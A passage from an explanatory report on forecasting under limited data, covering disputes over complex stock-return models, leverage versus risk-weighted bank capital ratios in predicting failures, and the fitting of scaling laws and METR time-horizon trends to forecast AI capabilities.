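| 12,000 features, minimum norm | 0.56 | 0.34 |
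| 12,000 features, penalty chosen from past data | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The complex models' performance rose and fell with that of the 12-month average. Guo and colleagues also reran the model 100 times with predictors from other, randomly chosen periods. About two-thirds of those runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the run with the real predictors.

Other critics, whose work Nagel summarises, question how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. Jonathan Berk objects that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 draws of the random numbers, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts across draws before measuring performance, and the advantage of complexity disappeared. Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging many small models in effect creates a complex one.

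In their full reply, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud maintain that the criticisms have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and stress that small samples limit what any model can learn. A related paper, *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), uses ridge regressions with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability of returns. A poor forecasting record therefore doesn't prove that returns are unpredictable, but knowing this doesn't help an investor with 12 months of data.

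Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and the strategy no longer succeeded. Nagel points out that these artificial predictors had constant volatility, which removed the volatility timing. His own test kept the changes in volatility, and the strategy still succeeded. The critics have the better case on the 12-month results.

Nagel thinks complex models will often beat simple ones that leave out relevant predictors. He finds a later study by Kelly, Malamud and two co-authors more convincing. It applies the same kind of features to a large panel of individual US stocks, and its model performs much better with 360 months of training data than with 12. With the market index, the shorter window did better, which is hard to explain if the model was learning from the data.

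### Effective complexity

The usual measure of effective complexity is the effective degrees of freedom, which measures how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. For a ridge regression with an intercept, Guo and colleagues give it as

1 + the sum of d²/(d² + z) over all directions

where z is the penalty and d² is how much the features vary in a given direction. Without a penalty, every direction in which the features vary adds 1, so an ordinary regression with 15 predictors and an intercept scores 16. With a huge penalty, each direction adds almost nothing, and a model with thousands of features scores close to 1, the same as a plain average. When Guo and colleagues let past data choose the penalty for the 12,000-feature model, the median was 2.5 with 12 months of data and 41 with 120. In 48% of months, the 12-month version chose the largest penalty available.

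Effective degrees of freedom measure only the fit to the training data, not the error on new data. With 12 observations, a minimum-norm model with 12,000 features and an ordinary regression with 12 parameters both have 12 effective degrees of freedom. In the pure-noise example, however, fitting adds an error of 0.001 for the first model, while the second has no finite expected error.

The weights a forecast puts on past outcomes are a better guide to its variance than its number of parameters. If a forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes with independent noise of variance σ², and the weights don't depend on that noise, its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. An average of 12 months has a variance of σ²/12. The rule that predicts this week's flu level will equal last week's has no fitted parameters, but its variance is σ² because it puts a weight of 1 on a single outcome.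 Pooling reduces the sum of squared weights by spreading the weight over more outcomes, and a ridge penalty reduces it by shrinking the weights. Pooling can add bias when the series differ, and a ridge penalty can add bias when the true effects are large.

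## Simple and risk-weighted capital rules for banks

A capital rule is a threshold rule that sets a minimum for some ratio, and a bank below the minimum has to raise capital or shrink. Banks rearrange their balance sheets to satisfy the ratios that regulators watch, so a capital rule can lose accuracy for reasons other than estimation error. Walmart's sales forecasts don't have this problem, because shoppers don't change what they buy to influence them. The regulator must choose which ratio to use and where to set the minimum, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested both choices.

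### Two ways to measure capital

A bank's capital is roughly its assets minus its debts, the amount it can lose before its depositors and lenders lose anything. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by the sum of the assets after each is multiplied by a weight that reflects its risk.

Suppose bank A has £60 billion of mortgages weighted at 50% and £40 billion of government bonds weighted at zero. Its risk-weighted assets are £30 billion. With £3 billion of capital, it has a leverage ratio of 3% and a risk-weighted ratio of 10%. Bank B has £100 billion of business loans weighted at 100% and £8 billion of capital, so both of its ratios are 8%. Bank A looks safer on the risk-weighted ratio and bank B on the leverage ratio. A 5% loss on its mortgages would use up all of bank A's capital, so its 10% ratio is misleading if the weight on mortgages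 is too low.

The weights come from the Basel accords, the international agreements on bank regulation. The first accord, in 1988, had only five weights, from 0% to 100%. In 1996 regulators began letting banks use their own models to calculate capital for trading risks, and Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended this to loans. Haldane and Madouros's figures for a typical large bank add up to about 1,000 to 2,300 fitted parameters for its loans, estimated from 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one cycle of crises. A trading model with 3,000 risk factors needs about 4.5 million variances and covariances, and banks often have less than five years of data for them. The leverage ratio needs none of these parameters. Haldane and Madouros call it a 1/N rule because it gives every pound of assets the same weight.

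### Large and small banks in the crisis

Haldane and Madouros compared the end-2006 capital ratios of banks that failed in the crisis with those of banks that survived. Their sample was about 100 banks worldwide, each with more than $100 billion in assets. They counted 37 as failures because they went into resolution, the official procedure for a failing bank, or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a highly significant difference, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

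In a logistic regression, each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31% lower odds of failure. An extra point on the risk-weighted ratio was associated with about 15% lower odds, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no relationship.

For 45 of the banks, Haldane and Madouros could also vary the definition of capital. The table shows how well each ratio fitted the failures, measured by McFadden's R², where zero means the ratio has no explanatory value.

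| Capital measured as | Divided by risk-weighted assets | Divided by total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, the broadest of the three | 0.023 | 0.177 |
| Core Tier 1, mainly common equity | 0.070 | 0.203 |
| Market value of equity | 0.071 | 0.216 |

The simplest ratio fitted about ten times better than the most complex one, and most of that gain came from dropping the risk weights.

At the end of 2006, Basel II had barely begun to take effect, so most loans still had a fixed weight from a short list. Estimation error in banks' loan models therefore can't explain much of the result, although Haldane and Madouros treat it as evidence against rules with many fitted parameters. The fixed weights may have been wrong, which is bias rather than variance, or banks may have learned to exploit them.

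The ranking reversed among about 8,500 US banks, most of them small and regional, of which 442 had gone into receivership since 2007. Here the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. When Haldane and Madouros put both ratios in one regression, a higher leverage ratio even went with more failures. The arithmetic explains why. If both ratios use the same capital, then

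leverage ratio / risk-weighted ratio = risk-weighted assets / total assets

and the right-hand side is the bank's average risk weight. Of two banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold riskier assets, as measured by the weights. Those banks failed more often, so the weights did contain useful information, and if anything they understated the differences in risk.

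Haldane and Madouros suggest two reasons for the reversal. US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, and the risk-weighted ratio would reflect this. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for small banks because their risks are easier to measure.

### Tests that isolate estimation error

Haldane and Madouros tested whether a complex model would do well for these simpler banks. Their model predicted failure from five standard indicators: the risk-weighted capital ratio, overdue loans, costs relative to income, return on assets, and liquid assets. They fitted it to a random sample of banks, used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, and repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. They compared it with models that used a single indicator and with a constant that gives every bank the same probability of failure.

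With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than the constant and every single-indicator model. With samples of 1,000, it did better than the constant but still worse than the model that used only liquid assets.

A sample of 100 banks is small for estimating weights on five indicators, because only about 5% of the banks failed, which leaves about five failures per sample on average. The regression formula pσ²/n gives a rough estimate of the error this adds. Estimating five weights from 100 banks adds an error of about 5% of the outcome's variance, so the indicators would have to explain more than that to be worth using. With 1,000 banks, the added error falls to 0.5%. Using liquid assets alone would add 0.1%, so the other four indicators together evidently explained less than about 0.4% more of the variance. However, Haldane and Madouros identified liquidity as the best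 single indicator only after seeing the results, and a regulator with 100 banks might have picked a worse one.

This is better evidence of estimation error than the comparison between the two capital ratios, because the banks and the indicators stayed the same and only the amount of data changed. The speech's simulation, in which a simple volatility model beat the true one on short samples, has the same advantage. The simple model became materially worse than the true one only with around 250,000 days of data, or 1,000 years.

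Haldane and Madouros also tested models of value at risk, which banks use to set capital for trading. A portfolio's losses should exceed its 95% value at risk only 5% of the time. Over 40 years of monthly forecasts, that is about 24 months, and a model that produces many more or many fewer breaches is wrong. For a portfolio of silver, wheat and hogs, two simple averages of past variances and covariances beat a more complex GARCH model when each had 20 to 30 years of data. With 75 years, the simple models still did at least as well. In a second test, on US shares from 2005 to 2012, simple and complex models performed similarly for portfolios of two or three shares. The simple model's lead grew as the portfolios expanded towards 100 shares, which added covariances to estimate.

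### Scoring a threshold by hits and false alarms

A regression gives each bank a probability of failure, but a regulator also needs to know where to set the minimum. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, scored thresholds directly. A rule predicts that a bank will fail if its ratio is below the threshold, and two numbers describe its accuracy:

- hit rate = failed banks below the threshold / all failed banks
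- false alarm rate = surviving banks below the threshold / all surviving banks

Raising the threshold can only increase both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method from wartime radar, plots the first against the second at every possible threshold. A perfect rule would have a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms.

The best point on the curve depends on the costs of the two errors and on how common failures are. Suppose 40 banks out of 100 will fail, and a higher threshold would raise the hit rate from 80% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 30% to 50%. The higher threshold would catch four more failures and flag twelve more sound banks, so it is worthwhile if a missed failure costs more than three times as much as a false alarm. If only four banks out of 100 will fail, the same change would catch 0.4 more failures on average and flag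 about 19 more sound banks, so a missed failure would have to cost more than 48 times as much.

For the big banks that Haldane and Madouros studied, the appropriate leverage ratio depended heavily on the weight given to each kind of error. A ratio of about 4% would have minimised the two kinds of error, but guarding against failure in the crisis would have required more than 7%. The Basel III agreement of 2010 set the minimum at 3%.

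Buckmann and colleagues used 2006 data on 76 banks with over $100 billion in assets. Besides the two capital ratios, they tested the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's deposits and other dependable funding with the amount it needs for its longer-term assets. They also tested a combined rule that predicts a bank will fail if any of the three ratios is below its threshold. For each hit rate from 5% to 95%, they searched for the thresholds that gave the fewest false alarms.

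Up to a hit rate of about 80%, the leverage ratio alone did as well as the combined rule, and both beat the other two ratios. At higher hit rates, the combined rule was best. These are the thresholds that each rule needed for a hit rate of 85%:

| Rule | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 5.00% | – | – |
| Risk-weighted ratio alone | – | 9.04% | – |
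| Stable funding ratio alone | – | – | 109% |
| All three combined | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |

A failed bank might have a leverage ratio of 4.8% and a stable funding ratio of 70%. A regulator using only the leverage ratio would have to raise the threshold above 4.8% to catch it, which would also flag every sound bank between 4.15% and 4.8%. The combined rule catches the bank through its weak funding, so the leverage threshold can stay at 4.15%. This advantage matters little at low hit rates, because the leverage ratio already identifies the most obvious failures.

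Some of the combined rule's advantage is automatic, because three thresholds can never do worse than one on the data used to choose them. The search can always set two of them so low that they have no effect. Buckmann and colleagues report that their results broadly held with 2005 data, and they also ran out-of-sample tests. Three thresholds are still very few compared with the thousands of parameters in a large bank's models.

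Saunders and Willison (2021), in *Measure for measure*, applied the same method to 118 UK-focused banks, from tiny ones to some with over £1 trillion in assets. They classed 22 banks as distressed because supervisors gave them the worst possible score between July 2007 and December 2008. For banks with assets above £5 billion, combining the three ratios gave slightly fewer false alarms at hit rates over 75%. For smaller banks, the combination was no better than the best single ratio at hit rates above 70%. Adding supervisors' scores for governance quality reduced false alarms for small banks but not for large ones. With only 22 distressed banks, each one changes the overall hit rate by 4.5 percentage points, but the contrast between large and small banks mostly held when they changed the definitions or randomly resampled the data.

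### Goodhart's law

The risk-weighted ratio was regulators' main capital measure before the crisis, and Buckmann and colleagues found that it was the worst predictor of failure. They suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason: a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

José De Gregorio, an economist at the University of Chile, had made this objection when Haldane and Madouros presented their work. *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee* (De Gregorio, 2012) supports simple rules in general but argues that leverage predicted failure mainly because it was unregulated. Banks keep a regulated ratio above its limit, so the low values that would have signalled trouble rarely appear. De Gregorio expected that the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor if regulators had limited leverage instead.

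This can happen without deception. If a limit halves the standard deviation of a ratio across banks, the variance in outcomes that the ratio explains falls by three-quarters, even if each extra point of capital protects a bank as well as before. A regulated ratio may therefore predict outcomes poorly because the rule is working. Saunders and Willison raise the same possibility for the leverage and funding ratios, which became requirements for some UK banks after the crisis.

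Banks can also meet the limit while taking more risk. De Gregorio describes how they moved from assets with high weights into mortgages, whose 50% weight was probably too low. This raised their borrowing much more than their risk-weighted assets. Banks that set the weights with their own models can also understate the risk. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, cites a 2014 study by Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche, who found that banks reported less risk after adopting internal models, especially if they were short of capital.

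Estimation error and manipulation need different remedies, because more data reduce estimation error but don't stop a bank from misreporting. But errors in the risk weights make them easier to exploit. A bank that wants the highest return on its capital will favour assets whose weights most understate their risk, much as a portfolio optimiser puts too much money into assets with overestimated returns. An honest bank that trusts the official weights could end up with the same assets as one that deliberately exploits them.

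North America is a rough test of Goodhart's law, because regulators there already limited the leverage ratio before the crisis. Buckmann and colleagues found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio in North America, but worse in the rest of the world. This fits Goodhart's law, as does the result for small US banks, but they note that the risks banks faced may also have differed between regions. In both regions, using the two ratios together worked better than using either alone.

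Yang's results are harder to reconcile with Goodhart's law. She studied 417 failures of US commercial banks from 2008 to 2012, controlling for the banks' loan quality, profits, funding and local economy. All these banks had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. For the smallest 90%, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better, as Goodhart's law would suggest. For the largest 10%, the leverage ratio predicted failure better, and adding the risk-weighted ratio didn't improve the prediction. Both groups were subject to the minimum, so its existence can't explain this difference, though it may have constrained them to different degrees.

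Yang suggests that large banks used internal models to hide risk, but her data make this unlikely to be the main reason. US rules generally required such models only of banks with assets above $250 billion or large foreign exposures, and hardly any of the 100 largest banks failed. The failed banks in her "large" group were therefore mostly mid-sized. The ratios also identified nearly the same number of failures.

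Other studies disagree too. Yang reports that Arturo Estrella and colleagues, using failures from 1989 to 1993, found the leverage and risk-weighted ratios equally good at predicting failure up to two years ahead, and the risk-weighted ratio better over longer periods. David Mayes and Hanno Stremmel found the leverage ratio slightly better between 1992 and 2012. In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), Aikman, Galesic and colleagues found that simple indicators often beat complex ones in predicting which banks failed in the crisis, and that short decision trees could do about as well as regressions that need more information.

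Capital may not be the right measure for predicting crises in whole countries. In *Bank Capital Redux*, Jordà, Richter and colleagues (2017) studied 17 countries from 1870 to 2013 and found that the banking system's capital ratio did not help predict financial crises. Measures of liquidity, such as the ratio of loans to deposits, did. This doesn't contradict the results for individual banks, since a capital ratio can identify the weakest banks in a crisis without predicting when a crisis will come.

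De Gregorio advised limiting a few ratios and using a wider set to forecast failures. Haldane and Madouros recommended giving the leverage and risk-weighted ratios equal standing, because a leverage limit alone would encourage banks to take more risk per pound of assets.

A risk-weighted capital requirement and a leverage ratio can each make the other harder to evade. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets with a true average risk weight of 50%. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs £4 billion. By reporting an average weight of 25%, it could reduce this to £2 billion. A minimum leverage ratio of 3% would still require £3 billion, halving the gain from misreporting.

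### Fixed buffers and complicated rulebooks

A simple rule can also respond to the wrong thing. Basel III advises regulators to raise capital requirements when credit grows quickly and relax them when it contracts. *A Static Capital Buffer is Hard To Beat* (Canzoneri, Diba and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compared such rules with a small fixed buffer in a model of the economy.

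In a model by Canzoneri and colleagues, deposit insurance and limited liability tempt banks to make loans that are bad for society, because the banks keep the profits and escape some of the losses. Higher capital requirements remove the temptation but leave households with fewer deposits, which are useful for making payments. The best rule the researchers could devise sets the requirement just high enough to prevent excessive risk-taking. A regulator would have to know every shock hitting the economy to follow it. The requirement should rise in a downturn caused by falling productivity, for example, but also in a boom caused by cheaper investment, so no fixed response to the business cycle is right.

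In the best version of the Basel rule that Canzoneri and colleagues found, the response to credit was almost zero, so the rule was practically a fixed buffer. The fixed buffer did nearly as well as the best rule. It works because a requirement slightly above the ideal level deprives households of only a little convenience, while one slightly below it can set off a wave of risky lending and bank failures.

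Canzoneri and colleagues assume an unweighted requirement because real regulators have limited information. Their paper does not test the leverage ratio against risk weights, and they acknowledge that a high enough weight on risky loans would solve the problem in their model.

Simple rules may also be easier to evade. Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026), in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, used a language model to rank changes in bank regulation in 21 countries by strictness and complexity. They tracked SRISK, an estimate of how much capital the financial system would lack in a crisis. SRISK fell by about 22% over two years after changes that made regulation both stricter and more complex, but the fall disappeared within a year after changes that made it stricter without adding much complexity. Ellis and colleagues think banks found ways around the simpler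 rules.

They describe this evidence as preliminary and did not observe the evasion directly. They also sorted the changes by strictness into only two halves, so the complex changes in the stricter half may have been stricter than the simple ones. In that case, complexity itself would explain less of the effect.

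## Fitted curves for AI capabilities

Haldane and Madouros had 37 failed banks to learn from. Forecasters of the most capable AI systems have even fewer cases, because only a few models a year set a new record. Most forecasters extrapolate from training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or from the release dates of past models.

### From compute to loss

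A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it does this. At a loss of 2, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and described their losses with a scaling law, known as the Chinchilla law after a model they built with its help:

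loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the language model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The three terms roughly match the noise, bias and estimation error of any fitted forecast. The law also has five parameters of its own (E, A, B, α and β) that researchers have to estimate.

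In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI read the data off DeepMind's published plots and refitted the law. The last three rows of the table show what each fit implies for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Original fit, 2022 | Re-fit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406 and 0.339 | 482 and 0.348 |
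| B and β | 411 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best model size for the same compute | 41 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |
| Best amount of data for the same compute | 2.4 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |

B is five times larger in the re-fit, but larger values of β and E offset most of the difference, so the two versions predict similar losses. But they imply different ways of allocating compute, with 59 tokens per parameter under the original estimates and 18 under the re-fit. Two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used support the re-fit, and Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

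The original confidence intervals did not show this. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals so narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably made fewer than 500. The fitting routine had apparently stopped before it reached the best values, so the error was partly numerical and not just due to a shortage of data. But B is hard to estimate even when the routine works, with a standard error of about 1,300 in the re-fit.

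### From loss to test scores

Loss is only an indirect guide to what a model can do. The usual next step is to assume that the score on a test is a smooth function of loss, such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

This adds three parameters for every test. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found a close fit of this kind on only 18 (39%). On others, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped after a long flat stretch, or followed no clear pattern. More data would make the estimates of a, b and c more precise, but it wouldn't help on a test where the equation is wrong.

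The pattern also depends on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used different models and question formats. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared when the losses covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web text can change which of two training datasets seems to produce the better model.

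With enough data, a forecaster can use a neural network instead of an equation. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network with 19.5 million parameters on 9,504 records of how scores changed during training. Given the first 20% of a new training run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic scaling laws, which have four parameters per test, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future losses.

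Pooling explains this result, as it did for Walmart's sales. The network could learn from 144 training runs and 66 tests, many of which resembled the cases it had to predict. It could also use the early part of each new run. Someone forecasting next year's best model has neither a large set of similar cases nor early results from that model's training run.

### A backtest of six paths

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of forecasting frontier models, meaning the best models at a given date or level of compute. They used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as reasoning and mathematics. The direct paths fit an S-shaped curve,

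score = logistic(a × input + b), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

and the input is either the release date or the logarithm of compute. The indirect paths first fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from ability to the score. One ability measure was PC-1, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures most of the variation between models. The other was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

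Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each path to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

| Path to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
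| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The indirect paths fit four numbers instead of two, yet they are no more flexible. If ability = c × input + d, and score = logistic(k × ability + m), then

score = logistic(kc × input + kd + m)

which is the direct curve again, with kc in place of a and kd + m in place of b. The extra step only changes which data determine those two numbers. The direct path uses one benchmark's record-setters, and the first training group, with nine or ten models, can contain only a few of them. The indirect path fits its S-curve to every model, and PC-1 draws on several benchmarks, so noise in any one of them matters less.

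The path from compute through Elo also fits its S-curve to every model, but it had the largest error. The same kind of S-curve worked well when the forecast started from release dates, so the error probably comes from the line that predicts Elo from compute. The compute figures cover only the main training run, while Elo also reflects later training that teaches a model to give answers people like. Compute is also harder to measure than a release date. Pimpale and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to adjust the compute figures for models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

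Chance may also have played a part. Each group has few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so one bad prediction could account for much of the 0.197. For the same reason, the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is weak evidence that PC-1 is better than Elo.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast January 2026 scores on harder tests by predicting Elo from release date and scores from Elo. They made one forecast for simple agents (models with a few basic tools) and another for the best agents anyone had built around a model.

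| Test | Simple agents | Best agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high, well within the backtest's typical error. Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest scores published by January. The forecast for simple agents was much too low, since several models had scored above 70% on the benchmark's leaderboard with little more than a command line. Better models had produced most of the gain that Pimpale and colleagues expected from elaborate agents. They had warned that new methods of training models to reason might make their forecasts too low.

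RE-Bench scores were forecast to reach the expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, passed four RE-Bench tasks on 86% to 100% of its attempts. METR's pass marks aren't on the same scale as the forecast, but the result suggests that the December date was too late.

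### Time horizons

A benchmark stops being informative when the best models score close to 100%. METR proposed a measure without that ceiling in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR calculates horizons and their growth as follows:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task and average their successful times, or estimate the time if nobody has succeeded.
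2. Have the AI model attempt each task several times.
3. Fit the curve P(success) = logistic(s × (log h − log t)), where t is the task's length, h is the horizon and s is the slope.
4. Fit a straight line to log h against the release dates of record-setting models. Its slope gives the doubling time.

For example, a model with a horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.7 would succeed on 76% of one-hour tasks and 38% of ten-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be 41 minutes. Horizons measure the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

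METR fits two parameters for each model, but one of them, the slope, may not be worth estimating for each model separately. When METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, a single slope shared by every model gave better predictions than separate slopes. Shrinking the separate slopes towards their average also improved the predictions, and more shrinkage improved them further.

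Until March 2026, METR shrank the slopes of its fitted curves towards zero. Zero is a poor default, because it would mean that a model does equally well on one-minute and ten-hour tasks. Removing this shrinkage lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A more flexible curve can also predict better than a simpler one if all the models share it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to fit a spline, a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The spline predicted left-out results better than METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so difficulty rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

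This could have exaggerated growth while the best models were in that range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of about 4 minutes for a 2023 version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). But the last two figures imply a doubling time of about 113 days, so growth remained fast after models had left the flat stretch.

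The horizons are very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Almost all of that difference came from the RE-Bench tasks. The estimate also fell, from 12 hours to 9, when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. With those added successes, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

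The growth rate is less sensitive to such choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line shifts without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 would move a forecast date by about five months.

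### Four curves and one history

An exponential trend is a straight line in log h, but other curves fit the same data. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results. One was a straight line, two allowed growth to accelerate, and the fourth levelled off. All four predicted left-out results almost equally well. The table gives the average date, with a 95% interval, at which the 50% horizon reaches a month or 125 years of human work. The forecasters behind the AI 2027 timeline model associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated programming.

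| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The quadratic's average date for reaching 125 years is a year and a half before the straight line's interval begins. Each interval includes the uncertainty in one curve's parameters but not the possibility that the curve itself is wrong. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the author's prior belief about that date.

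Estimates of current AI capability disagree even more when the required success rate is higher. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for a recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5. The reanalysis gave 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition, and one of them suspected that noise in the estimated human times had made the 5-minute figure too low. On the straight-line trend, the projected date for 80% success on one-month tasks shifts from February 2029 to October 2030 depending on the definition.

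In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the data supported a plateau just as well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons and found that growth had been fastest in June 2025 and was already slowing. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison favoured the S-curve, because they had fitted it to minimise that error, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm.

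An S-curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. The best horizon in June 2025 was about an hour and a half, so the ceiling would be somewhere above three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, and even the lower end of the 95% interval for its horizon was 5.3 hours. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model with separate S-curves for basic and reasoning abilities, which predicted a plateau after mid-2026. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

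Few of these comparisons scored the curves on later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) scored eight curves this way on four measures of ability: METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

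On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem step by step before answering, and OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. They brought an immediate jump in ability, followed by growth two to three times as fast as before. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

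The two lines use four parameters, two more than a single line. The extra parameters were worthwhile because the trend really had changed, and a single line would have been biased. But Epoch AI knew when to start the second line. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and would have needed to guess the date of the change and the size of the jump.

### When the trend changed

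A straight line through log horizons has only two parameters, but the forecaster still has to choose how far back the data should go. The table uses METR's January 2026 doubling times to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 44 hours |
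| Since 2024 | 89 days | 120 hours |

The longer record gives a more stable estimate, but much of it predates the speed-up. An estimate from the shorter record responds sooner to changes but relies on fewer models. Investors face the same trade-off when choosing an estimation window. The estimates also depend on the tasks. The middle figure was 165 days before METR revised its task suite, and only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

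In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how quickly her forecast went wrong. On January 14, 2026, she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours, and raised that figure in case the recent speed-up was real. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

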